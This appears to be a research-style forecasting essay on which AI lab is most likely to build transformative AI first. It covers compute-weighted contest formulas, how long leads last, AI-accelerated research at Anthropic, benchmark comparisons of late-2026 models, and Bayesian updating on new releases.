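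With less than a month of 2026 left, FutureSearch's choice of Anthropic looks narrowly right. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index and shares the top of Epoch AI's index with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. FutureSearch would probably have been wrong if the question had closed then. OpenAI now looks closer to first place than Google does, except in Arena's ranking by users.

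One correct choice is weak evidence for the weights used to make it. Only three labs were serious candidates, so a forecaster picking among them at random had a one in three chance of being right.

### When a lab with less compute leads

Anthropic's record is the obvious objection to using compute in these forecasts at all. At the end of 2025 it used about two thirds as much compute as OpenAI, and less than DeepMind. Yet in January FutureSearch thought Anthropic's model was probably the best available, and Anthropic is narrowly ahead again now. Meta, by contrast, had nearly as much compute as Anthropic and has never led.

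Anthropic's lead rules out the idea that the lab with the most compute always wins, but it is much weaker evidence about whether compute improves a lab's chances. If compute made no difference, each of the five labs would have had a 20% chance of leading. Anthropic's chance would have been 19% with r = 1 and 17% with r = 2. The likelihood ratios between these three hypotheses are close to 1, so Anthropic's lead gives a forecaster hardly any reason to prefer one to another. A much larger exponent, r = 5, would have given Anthropic an 8% chance, so a forecaster who held that view should now be considerably less confident in it.

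Defenders of compute also reply that it acts with a delay, because new chips have to run experiments before they improve a model. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* (taekim) argues that Anthropic will probably suffer later for having underestimated how much compute it would need. OpenAI was making the same case to investors, whom it had an obvious interest in persuading.

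Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2024 allow a rough test. The bottom row shows who led a year later, according to the list of yearly leaders in the discussion of newcomers.

| Lab | Compute used, end of 2024 (millions) | Compute used, end of 2025 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 |
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 |
| Leader a year later | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |

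Using compute from one year earlier to predict the leading lab gives one right answer and one wrong one. Even the right answer is doubtful, because estimates of DeepMind's compute in 2024 range from 0.21 to 0.78 million and OpenAI may well have had more. Calling Gemini 3 the best model of late 2025 was also a close decision.

A longer delay makes Anthropic's lead harder to explain. Anthropic used 54% as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2024 and 68% as much at the end of 2025. If the models of December 2026 depended mainly on compute from two years earlier, Anthropic should be even further behind than its 2025 compute would suggest. So the delay doesn't explain the record so far, although it could still matter. If OpenAI moves clearly ahead during 2027 while the two labs' spending stays close, that would be some evidence that it does.

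### Unequal shares in the toy race

To apply the contest formula to the toy race, the forecaster needs a single input figure for each lab. Compute and talent are probably better multiplied than added, because chips are of little use without people who know what to run on them. She can give each lab a score for both and take the square root of the product. These scores are invented:

| Lab | Compute | Talent | Combined input |
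|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Money has no column of its own because it helps mainly by paying for the other two, and including it would count the same advantage twice. Other keeps its 12%, since nobody can measure the inputs of a lab that isn't on the list. The four named labs share the remaining 88%:

| Winner | Equal shares | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
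|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22% | 28.6% | 35.2% | 46.9% |
| B | 22% | 24.8% | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| C | 22% | 20.2% | 17.6% | 11.7% |
| D | 22% | 14.3% | 8.8% | 2.9% |
| Other | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

The figures for r = 1 are the ones to carry forward. A forecaster who trusts them less can use a lower r or average them with equal shares as before, but she should not do both, because that would count the same doubt twice. Averaging with half the weight on each gives A 28.6%, B 24.2%, C 19.8% and D 15.4%, very close to the column for r = 0.5.

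## The head start: how long a lead lasts

The contest formula ignores how far each lab has already come. Lab A gets 35.2% based on its chips and people, and would get the same figure if its models were a year behind Lab B's. To correct for this, a forecaster has to estimate how far ahead the leader is and how likely it is to keep that lead until somebody builds transformative AI.

### What a lead is

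A lead is the time, in months, that a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. If B will match A's current best model in three months, A's lead is three months, even if A improves in the meantime.

To tell how long a lead is, we have to convert the gap in scores into time. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI computes from more than 50 benchmarks, uses an arbitrary scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best models gained about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, so an 8-point gap equaled about a year of progress at the earlier pace and a little over six months at the later one. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on average, which was a lag of only four months.

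Most published lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Epoch AI reports, for example, that in October the best open-weight model scored as well in cybersecurity as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Such a lag equals the lead, meaning the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level, only if the follower now improves as fast as the leader did over those months. Suppose B is where A was six months ago, but B improves twice as fast. B needs three months to reach A's present level, so A's lead is three months. If neither changes speed, B catches up with A after six months.

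A larger compute budget may create a lead later, but it doesn't show that a lab has the better model today. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, Anthropic would go from about four fifths of OpenAI's spending to matching it in roughly nine months.

### Whether past progress counts

A head start does not change the odds in the memoryless race, but it helps if progress accumulates. Suppose the goal takes ten breakthroughs, A and B make them at the same average rate, and A already has two while B has none. A then wins 69% of the time. If the goal takes only three breakthroughs, the same head start gives A an 88% chance.

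*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that even a tiny head start can end a race. In its model, two companies gain experience as they do research, which raises their chance of success each month. Either company would make money researching alone, but both would expect a loss if both continued until one succeeded. The company that started first will also be the first to gain enough experience to expect a profit from continuing even against a rival. From then on it won't quit, so the follower will have to. Because both companies can foresee this, the follower drops out at the start, although its chance of winning may have been almost as good as the leader's.

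This result depends on the follower being unable to leapfrog the leader, which means becoming the favourite before the race ends. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways leapfrogging could happen. If the research has two stages, the follower may get lucky and finish the first stage before the leader. If companies learn about each other's progress only after a delay, the follower can catch up before the leader responds. When leapfrogging is possible, companies that are close together compete hard, and one drops out only if another gets far enough ahead. Christopher Harris and John Vickers found something similar in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). In their model, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows.

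AI looks much more like a race in which followers can overtake the leader than one in which a moderate lead is decisive. Labs need several advances, they hide their best models, and they can earn a lot of money without being first. Meta has never led and is still in the race. But a moderate lead would become decisive if investors decided that a follower could no longer win and stopped funding it.

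### A formula for the leader's chance

Suppose A leads B by L months, and both improve at the same average speed. The gap still changes by luck, narrowing if a training run at A fails and widening if A makes a discovery. Let σ be the standard deviation of the change in the gap over one year, in months. If the changes in different years are independent, their variances add up, so the total change over T years has variance σ²T and standard deviation σ√T.

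The gap after T years then has roughly a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on L. If T is the horizon, meaning the time left until transformative AI arrives, A is first if the gap is still above zero:

P(A first) ≈ Φ(L / (σ√T)).

The normal distribution function, Φ(x), is the probability that a normal variable with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 falls below x, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%.

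With a hypothetical lead of three months and a σ of four months, the leader's chance of being first is 77% if transformative AI is one year away, 65% if it is four years away and 60% if it is nine. Quadrupling the horizon has the same effect as doubling σ or halving the lead.

The formula is approximate because it treats the finishing date as fixed, when good luck at either lab would bring it forward. It also covers only two labs. If A has two rivals, each three months behind, and luck affects each lab separately, A's chance of finishing first falls to 65% when the finish is one year away, 49% at four years and 44% at nine. It approaches one in three as the finish gets very distant.

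Uncertainty about the date can raise the leader's chance of finishing first. If the horizon is equally likely to be one year or nine, A's chance of beating a single rival is the average of 77% and 60%, about 69%. Using the average horizon of five years would give 63%.

Nobody outside the labs knows exactly what they have, so the size of the lead is uncertain, and this uncertainty usually lowers the leader's estimated chance. If the forecaster's estimate of three months has a standard error of three months, A's chance at one year falls from 77% to 73%. At four years it falls by only about one percentage point, because luck will matter more by then than any error in estimating today's lead.

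The formula can also allow for different speeds. If B gains d months on A each year, perhaps because it has more compute, L becomes L − dT. With d = 1, A's chance is 69% at one year, 45% at four and 31% at nine. B becomes the favourite after three years, when on average it has made up the whole lead.

### How followers catch up

The formula leaves out the help that followers get from the leader. They read its papers, test its products, and hire its staff. They can also train their models on the outputs of the leader's models, a method known as distillation. A follower that is far behind has more to copy than one that is close, so a large lead should shrink faster than a small one.

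The simplest way to include this is to assume that a fixed share of the gap closes each year. If half of it closes every 17 months, the yearly rate is k = ln 2 / (17/12), or about 0.49. The expected lead after T years is L × e^(−kT). Rivals also copy lucky discoveries, so the effects of luck fade too. The standard deviation of those effects after T years is σ√((1 − e^(−2kT)) / 2k).

After four years, a three-month lead shrinks to an expected 0.4 months, with a standard deviation of 4.0 months. The ratio is about 0.11, which gives the leader a 54% chance of being ahead instead of 65%.

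The 17-month figure is an assumption, and GPT-4's lead disappeared faster. In March 2023, GPT-4 was almost a year ahead of its rivals, measured by how long a competitor took to beat its score. If half the gap closed every 17 months, OpenAI would still have been about seven months ahead a year later. Instead, Anthropic had by then passed OpenAI's best released model. GPT-4 is an unusually favourable case for catch-up, though, because its lead was the longest on record and OpenAI may have had better unreleased models.

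Copying can also narrow a gap without closing it. Open-weight models have stayed about four months behind closed ones on average during 2026. A lab that depends on copying has to wait for something to copy, so it needs ideas of its own to be first. The calculation above assumes the gap shrinks towards zero, which is probably too favourable to such a lab.

### Why leads might grow

Some forecasters expect the opposite, because AI systems now help to build their successors. Their argument needs four premises:

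1. AI makes AI research much faster.
2. The leader gets more of this help than its rivals, because it uses its best models before anybody else can.
3. The extra research work produces better models, instead of waiting for chips to run experiments.
4. Rivals can't copy the results quickly enough to keep up.

If all four hold, a lead gives the leader better research tools, which increase the lead, which improves the tools again.

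*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known version. Its fictional leading company, OpenBrain, starts three to nine months ahead of its rivals. By early 2026 in the story, AI makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50% faster, and a later model triples the pace.

Suppose A's models raise its overall progress to 1.5 times the old pace, and B's weaker models raise B's progress to 1.2 times. In a year, A makes 18 months' worth of progress at the old pace, and B makes 14.4. If B started three months' worth of progress behind, it ends the year 6.6 months' worth behind. At its new speed, B needs 5.5 months to cover that gap, up from 2.5 months at the start, so A's lead has more than doubled.

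But the gap in ability can grow without the lead in time growing, as with the two cars on the motorway ramp. The lead grows only if B progresses more slowly than A did at the same stage, as it would if B had fewer chips or A's methods were secret.

There is now fairly good evidence that AI speeds up AI research. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. The environmental organisation Globaia reports that METR guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

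Part of the 1.9-times acceleration may be Anthropic catching up, however. When METR added other labs' models to the comparison, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR thinks the lower figure would be closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025, since a follower can improve quickly by learning what others already know. That figure would be too low if other labs had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks.

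There is also good evidence that a leader keeps its best tools to itself. The Indian Express reports that the models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased, and that three of them finished training between July and October. But other leading labs have private models too. Epoch AI found that by October, OpenAI's researchers were roughly doubling their use of coding agents every month. OpenAI also aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. If two labs automate research at about the same time, neither gains much on the other.

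Whether the extra work turns into progress is less certain. Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, yet overall progress only doubled. Either they overestimated the help or something else, such as compute for experiments, held them back. A shortage of compute would tend to favour the lab with the most chips, which isn't necessarily the one with the best model. METR looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress in the next 12 months and found no clear one.

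Participants at a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already disagreed about how much automation would matter. Some expected fully automated research and rapid acceleration, while others saw AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. METR's findings make the second view harder to defend, although people at Anthropic still direct the research.

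Secrecy is probably the weakest premise, though Anthropic is certainly trying to maintain it. The company withheld much of METR's evidence partly because publishing it would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to its co-founder Sam McCandlish (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). But forecasters who expect the fastest acceleration don't expect the secrets to hold. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training it, and perhaps the model itself. In the *AI 2027* scenario, China also steals one of OpenBrain's models.

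The table below uses the lead formula to show how much this matters. Its last column assumes that the expected gap doubles every 17 months, a rate chosen only to mirror the catch-up assumption. As before, A starts three months ahead of one rival and σ is four.

| Horizon | Lead neither grows nor shrinks on average | Half the gap closes every 17 months | Gap doubles every 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
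| 1 year | 77% | 72% | 83% |
| 2 years | 70% | 62% | 79% |
| 4 years | 65% | 54% | 77% |
| 9 years | 60% | 50% | 77% |

When leads grow, the leader's chance of winning levels off at 77%, because any gap grows, including one that B opens through early luck. So if automated research makes leads grow, the most likely winner is the lab that will be ahead when the growth starts, and the time left until then matters more to the forecast than the time left until transformative AI.

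### Who has led since 2018

In the list of yearly leaders used to estimate the chance of a newcomer, the leader at the end of one year still led at the end of the next in only three of eight cases.

That is roughly what the formula gives for small leads. With a lead of six weeks over each of two rivals and a σ of four months, the leader would still be in front a year later 49% of the time, or about four times in eight. Eight cases are too few to distinguish 49% from a rather lower rate.

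GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days from March 2023. No later model has led for more than 98 days. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two explanations, that GPT-4 was exceptional and that competition has become fiercer.

The seven-week figure understates how long a lab stays in front, because the model that takes first place often comes from the lab that already held it. OpenAI held first place for seven months in 2025 with o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in turn. By the index's scores and release dates, OpenAI led on about four fifths of days between March 2023 and early June 2026. By Globaia's count, the record passed from one lab to another 12 times between March 2023 and November 2026.

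The margins at these changes were mostly small. The table covers five of the changes, with scores from Epoch AI, including its page on GPT-4's lead. The last column converts points to months at 14 points a year, the pace Epoch AI found after September 2024.

| New leader | Date and model | Margin over the previous best | In months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2024, o1-mini | 6.6 points | 5.7 |
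| Google DeepMind | March 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 points | 1.7 |
| OpenAI | April 2025, o3 | 2.4 points | 2.1 |
| Google DeepMind | November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 points | 2.5 |
| OpenAI | December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro | 1.3 points | 1.1 |

Some changes in the lead are too small to confirm. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point on Epoch AI's index, giving Anthropic its first lead since 2024. Epoch AI recalculates the index as it adds models and tests, and a later version put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. Each score's uncertainty range is more than ten points wide.

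The same scores allow a rough check on σ. OpenAI was about two months ahead of Google at the end of April 2025 and five months ahead a year later. A change of three months in a year fits a σ of four. But Google was two and a half months ahead at one point in between, so the gap swung much further during the year. Release dates explain some of this, because a lab looks weakest just before it releases a new model. A forecaster who measures a lead the day after a release will usually overestimate it.

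In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record on Epoch AI's index to 174, according to Globaia. That was about 8 points above the best score in September, or nearly seven months of progress at a rate of 14 points a year. Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which now shares first place. OpenAI clearly hadn't copied Fable in eight days, so the two labs must have made similar progress in private. Automated research may be speeding up Anthropic's work, but it hasn't yet produced a large public lead.

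### Forecasts and leads in earlier races

People who watched the race closely have badly misjudged how long a lead would last. In December 2018, Elon Musk, who had left OpenAI's board earlier that year, emailed its leaders that their chance of being relevant beside Google and DeepMind was 0%. OpenAI released GPT-3 within two years. With σ at four, Google would have needed a lead of more than two years to justify putting OpenAI's chance of being ahead eight years later as low as 1%.

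Musk did make his assessment conditional on OpenAI's execution and resources not changing dramatically. But they did change, and Microsoft invested a billion dollars the following July and much more later. His email is therefore better evidence that forecasters shouldn't assume budgets will stay the same than that he misjudged OpenAI as it was.

Races between countries have usually had longer gaps. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists when various countries acquired several technologies of military or strategic importance. For five of them, the first two countries were:

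| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | Under 1 month |
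| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

The median gap is nine months, but definitions matter here, as they do for AI. The Soviet bomb of August 1953 was weaker than the American hydrogen bomb and had a different design. If only two-stage hydrogen bombs count, the gap is three years. Leaks also mattered, since the first Soviet atomic bomb copied a design supplied by Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project.

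The gap between the first and second to succeed is often much smaller for scientific discoveries. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in the early 1960s that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 cases of it. In about a fifth, the discoveries came within a year of each other, and in about a third they were at least ten years apart. Because the study included only discoveries made by more than one person, it can't show how common these are. Still, given these cases, it isn't surprising that labs with similar training, tools and published research reach the same result within months.

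The best default is to assume that the leading AI lab is weeks or a few months ahead of its nearest rival. A forecaster who assumes that today's leader is ahead by a year or more needs strong evidence about what that lab has not made public.

### How the date affects the winner

Leads erode over time, so today's leader is more likely to build transformative AI first if it arrives soon. Beliefs about who will build it are therefore linked to beliefs about when it will arrive.

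Forecasts of the date can change a lot in a few months. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In November, both joined the forecast that AI able to replace human researchers will arrive in 2027. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that slightly below 50%.

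A shorter race raises the leader's chance only modestly unless leads also grow. If the race ended when AI could replace software engineers, Kokotajlo's revision in April would have shortened it from about 3.6 years to 2.2. With a three-month lead over one rival and a σ of four, that raises the leader's chance from 65% to 69%. If the race lasted one year, the chance would be 77%.

How much a shorter horizon helps the leader also depends on why it is shorter. If the goal is closer than people thought, fewer discoveries remain and the leader benefits. If every lab works twice as fast, they still have to make the same discoveries, and rivals have about as many chances to overtake as before. The leader then gains much less than the formula gives for a shorter T, unless luck depends on calendar time, as it does when a new data centre opens late. METR's findings about Anthropic could support either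 view, because faster progress might come from private tools or from methods that every lab will soon have.

In the toy race, each contender's chance of winning can depend on when transformative AI arrives. The invented figures below give those chances for arrival by the end of 2030 and for later arrival, with A as today's leader. If early and late arrival are equally likely, the chances average to the figures from inputs alone. "Other" keeps its values from the discussion of newcomers.

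| Winner | Arrives by the end of 2030 | Arrives later | Even odds on the date | 75% chance of early arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 25.4% | 35.2% | 40.1% |
| B | 27% | 25.8% | 26.4% | 26.7% |
| C | 16.5% | 18.7% | 17.6% | 17.1% |
| D | 6% | 11.6% | 8.8% | 7.4% |
| Other | 5.5% | 18.5% | 12% | 8.8% |

Raising the chance of early arrival from 50% to 75% adds about five percentage points to A's probability, mostly from Other. B's hardly changes, because B is close enough to win if arrival is early and strong enough to win if it is late. The forecaster can keep using the 50% column until she has reason to change her view of the arrival date.

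## How a new model, or a pause, should change the estimate

The forecaster in the toy race now has a probability for every contender, with A at 35.2% and B at 26.4%. Suppose B releases a model stronger than she expected. To apply Bayes' rule, she has to judge how likely such a release was if B will be first, and how likely it was if someone else will be.

She gives a strong release a 50% chance if B will be first and a 35% chance otherwise, because labs that don't win have good releases too. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.35, or about 1.43. The overall probability of a strong release was 0.5 × 0.264 + 0.35 × 0.736 = 0.3896, so B's probability rises from 26.4% to 0.132 / 0.3896, or 33.9%. Each other contender's probability falls by about a tenth of its previous value.

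| Winner | Before the release | After a strong release by B | After a weak release by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35.2% | 31.6% | 37.5% |
| B | 26.4% | 33.9% | 21.6% |
| C | 17.6% | 15.8% | 18.7% |
| D | 8.8% | 7.9% | 9.4% |
| Other | 12% | 10.8% | 12.8% |

The last column gives her figures if the release had been weak, which had a 50% chance if B will be first and a 65% chance otherwise. Weighting B's two possible figures by how likely each outcome was gives 0.39 × 33.9% + 0.61 × 21.6% = 26.4%, the probability she started with. This weighted average must always equal the old figure. If it were higher, she would expect the release to raise her estimate for B, so she should raise it now. Someone who raises a lab's chances after every strong release but never lowers them after a weak one breaks this rule.

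Most releases are about as strong as expected, so they should barely change the estimate. If B has released a model every six months and each has scored close to the trend, another such model might have a 90% chance of appearing on time if B will be first and an 88% chance otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 1.02, which raises B's probability of being first from 26.4% to 26.8%. A missed date would matter more. Its chance would be 10% if B will be first and 12% otherwise, so B's probability would fall to 23%.

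Headlines usually report a new model's whole lead over its rivals, although part of that lead already existed. Claude Fable 5 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026 with 64.9 points, about five ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. But Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.8, was already ahead of GPT-5.5, and Fable beat Opus by 5.7%, or about 3.5 points. Anthropic's lead therefore grew by only that amount, and anyone who expected Anthropic to improve at its usual pace should have discounted some of that gain too.

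### The release cycle

Two equally capable labs can take turns appearing to lead if they release models at different times. In this example, the private models of labs X and Y are always equally good and improve by 14 points a year, the recent pace on Epoch AI's index. X releases its best model every January and July, and Y every April and October. Each new model is three months newer than the rival's latest release, so it scores 3.5 points higher and leads for three months, until the rival's next release. Each lab therefore appears to be ahead for half the year.

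A forecaster who applied a ratio of 1.43 at every change of leader would move X from 50% to 59% in January, back to 50% in April and up again in July. She could have predicted all of these moves, so none of them reflects new information.

The correction is to compare models at equal age. If S is a model's score, t its release date and g the rate of progress, the adjusted gap between X and Y is

(S_X − S_Y) − g × (t_X − t_Y).

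X's July model scores 3.5 points higher than Y's April model, but it is a quarter of a year newer. At 14 points of progress per year, the adjusted gap is 3.5 − 14 × 0.25 = 0.

Correcting for release dates can remove much of a lab's apparent lead. METR rates models by the length of programming task they can complete, measured by how long the task would take a human programmer. Timothy Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached 12 hours, twice the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 two months earlier. OpenAI's figure had doubled in the four months before that, from three hours for GPT-5 to six for GPT-5.2. At that pace, it would grow by a factor of about 1.4 in two months, so a lab level with OpenAI should have reached about 8.5 hours by February. Measured in doublings, the later release date therefore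 accounts for half of Anthropic's apparent lead.

The other half may be noise, since a score of 8.5 hours is well inside METR's range for Opus 4.6, which ran from 5 to 66 hours. The range was that wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR had little left to test it with.

When a lab has released several models, a forecaster can instead fit a line through their scores and compare the labs' lines at the same date. This uses more data but requires choosing which models to include. METR found that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, on the discussion site LessWrong, redrew the same chart for public models only, for Opus models only and for the largest models of each period. A single jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fitted well. This fit and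 METR's give noticeably different forecasts for a year ahead.

People who follow the labs closely expect the lead to change hands as new models come out. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index, with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro close behind (The Decoder, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*). When Opus 4.6 took the lead in February, The Decoder already expected OpenAI's next coding model, Codex 5.3, to pull ahead in coding once Artificial Analysis had finished testing it (*Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*).

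### GPT-5 and the role of expectations

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. It was at least on trend by METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete, though the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models, called it overhyped and underwhelming. By Lee's figures, the task length for OpenAI's best model doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, from 4 minutes to 40, and then about every four months between o1 and GPT-5, from 40 minutes to three hours.

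Two forecasters could agree on all of this and still update very differently. Suppose both gave OpenAI a 30% chance of being first. One had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and thought it had a 60% chance if OpenAI would be first and 30% otherwise. No leap came, so her ratio is 0.4 / 0.7 and OpenAI falls to about 20%. The other had thought a leap unlikely in any case, at 15% and 10%. His ratio is 0.85 / 0.9, and OpenAI falls only to 29%. (All these figures are invented.)

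The name GPT-5 encouraged people to expect a leap. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each been a large step in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but GPT-5 was not. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the base models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and that almost all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training. Customers had already seen much of that progress in reasoning models such as o3.

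Marcus's complaint was mostly about the language-model approach as a whole. If language models are levelling off, every lab that depends on them is affected, so the forecast should mainly shift to a later date. His complaint isn't evidence that OpenAI is falling behind Google or Anthropic.

OpenAI had also given better evidence of its position than GPT-5 itself. In July 2025, weeks before the launch, it announced that an experimental model had solved enough problems for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The model wasn't GPT-5, and OpenAI didn't plan to release anything that good at mathematics for months.

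### Fable and Astra in November 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out only eight days apart, so a forecaster can compare them almost directly.

| Measure | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, highest setting | 65 | 62 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 79% | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, set-up adapted to OpenAI's models | – | 100% |
| Epoch AI's index | joint first | joint first |
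| Epoch AI's own work, graded by hand | 82% | 65% |

PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives Fable an index score of 65. Fable's three-point lead disappears at the next lower setting. Google's result was arguably the bigger news of the month. Its best score rose 10 points between late October and mid-November, compared with 7 for Anthropic and 5 for OpenAI. Google probably trailed in October partly because its models were older.

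Fable scored 79% and Astra 70.3% on the standard version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. With an adapted set-up, Astra scored 100%, a gain more than three times the gap between the two models. The Astra scores are ARC Prize's own, quoted by thezvi, and the Fable score is in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, explained the difference between the set-ups when the earlier GPT-6 Astra got 99.9% in September. The adapted set-up preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next. This is reasonable if OpenAI's products work the same way, but it means the score isn't comparable with those of models that ran without it. A forecaster should use the standard scores to compare the labs, and treat the 100% as evidence of what OpenAI can get out of its model when it controls the software around it.

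Epoch AI's work test gives the largest difference, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring 17 points below Fable 5.2 although the two tie on Epoch AI's index. The test, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), gave six recent models tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

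Other comparisons favour Astra. The research firm SemiAnalysis built a test, GDPx, from 206 tasks in the eleven fields it considers most valuable, including chip design, biology, alignment and improving AI itself. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked Astra first overall but found it poor at software engineering. The September version had a similar profile. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of Epoch AI's index but scored 164 on the software part, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

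Astra is also cheaper. On most of the charts OpenAI published, its new models reach a given score at a much lower price than Anthropic's, though OpenAI chose the charts, so they probably favor its models. Cost matters a good deal if a lab wants to run thousands of agents on its own research. Overall, thezvi considers Astra highly intelligent but very poor at working out what the user wanted.

OpenAI's mathematics results belong alongside these scores, though they come from models that customers couldn't use at the time. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that the company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and that after an upgrade to a stronger base model, they began solving long-standing questions one after another. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has also solved open problems, including two in theoretical physics, but Anthropic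 has not matched OpenAI's run of results in mathematics.

A proof is unusually good evidence of a model's ability, since a lab can't get one by tuning the model to do well on a ranking, but it is weaker evidence about who will build transformative AI first. Mathematics suits current training methods because a computer can check the answers, and most research is harder to check. OpenAI also chose to use compute on famous problems. A rival with an equally strong model that used its compute elsewhere would have no proofs, so the likelihood ratio in OpenAI's favor is lower than the achievement suggests.

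### Which measure predicts being first

Nobody has built transformative AI, so forecasters can't check these measures against the outcome. The winner will need AI that can improve AI, and then AI that can do nearly all cognitive work. At best, forecasters can judge which measure comes closest to measuring those abilities.

On that basis, hand-graded work deserves more weight than an index of short tests. Naam makes a related argument about dates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier. He compares trends in benchmarks with usage data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the length of the tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than we would expect from METR's chart or the *AI 2027* scenario. We can't use his data to rank the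 labs, because Anthropic hasn't published anything comparable.

Epoch AI's work test is limited because it covers only a few kinds of task at one small organisation. A lab whose models are bad at writing Epoch AI's reports might still be excellent at designing training runs. Astra ranks first on the GDPx test, which includes AI research. Forecasters would most like to know how much each lab's best internal model speeds up that lab's own research. METR has measured this at Anthropic, but no outside group has published a similar study of OpenAI or Google.

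Multiplying the likelihood ratios from several measures overstates the evidence unless each result is new information once the others are known. Benchmarks overlap heavily, so a model that does well on one usually does well on the next. Suppose a lab starts at 50% and its new model gets five good results. If each result had a ratio of 1.2 regardless of the others, the total would be 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, and the lab would rise to 71%. If the first has a ratio of 1.2 and the other four, because of the overlap, have ratios of only 1.02 each, the total is about 1.3 and the lab rises to 57%.

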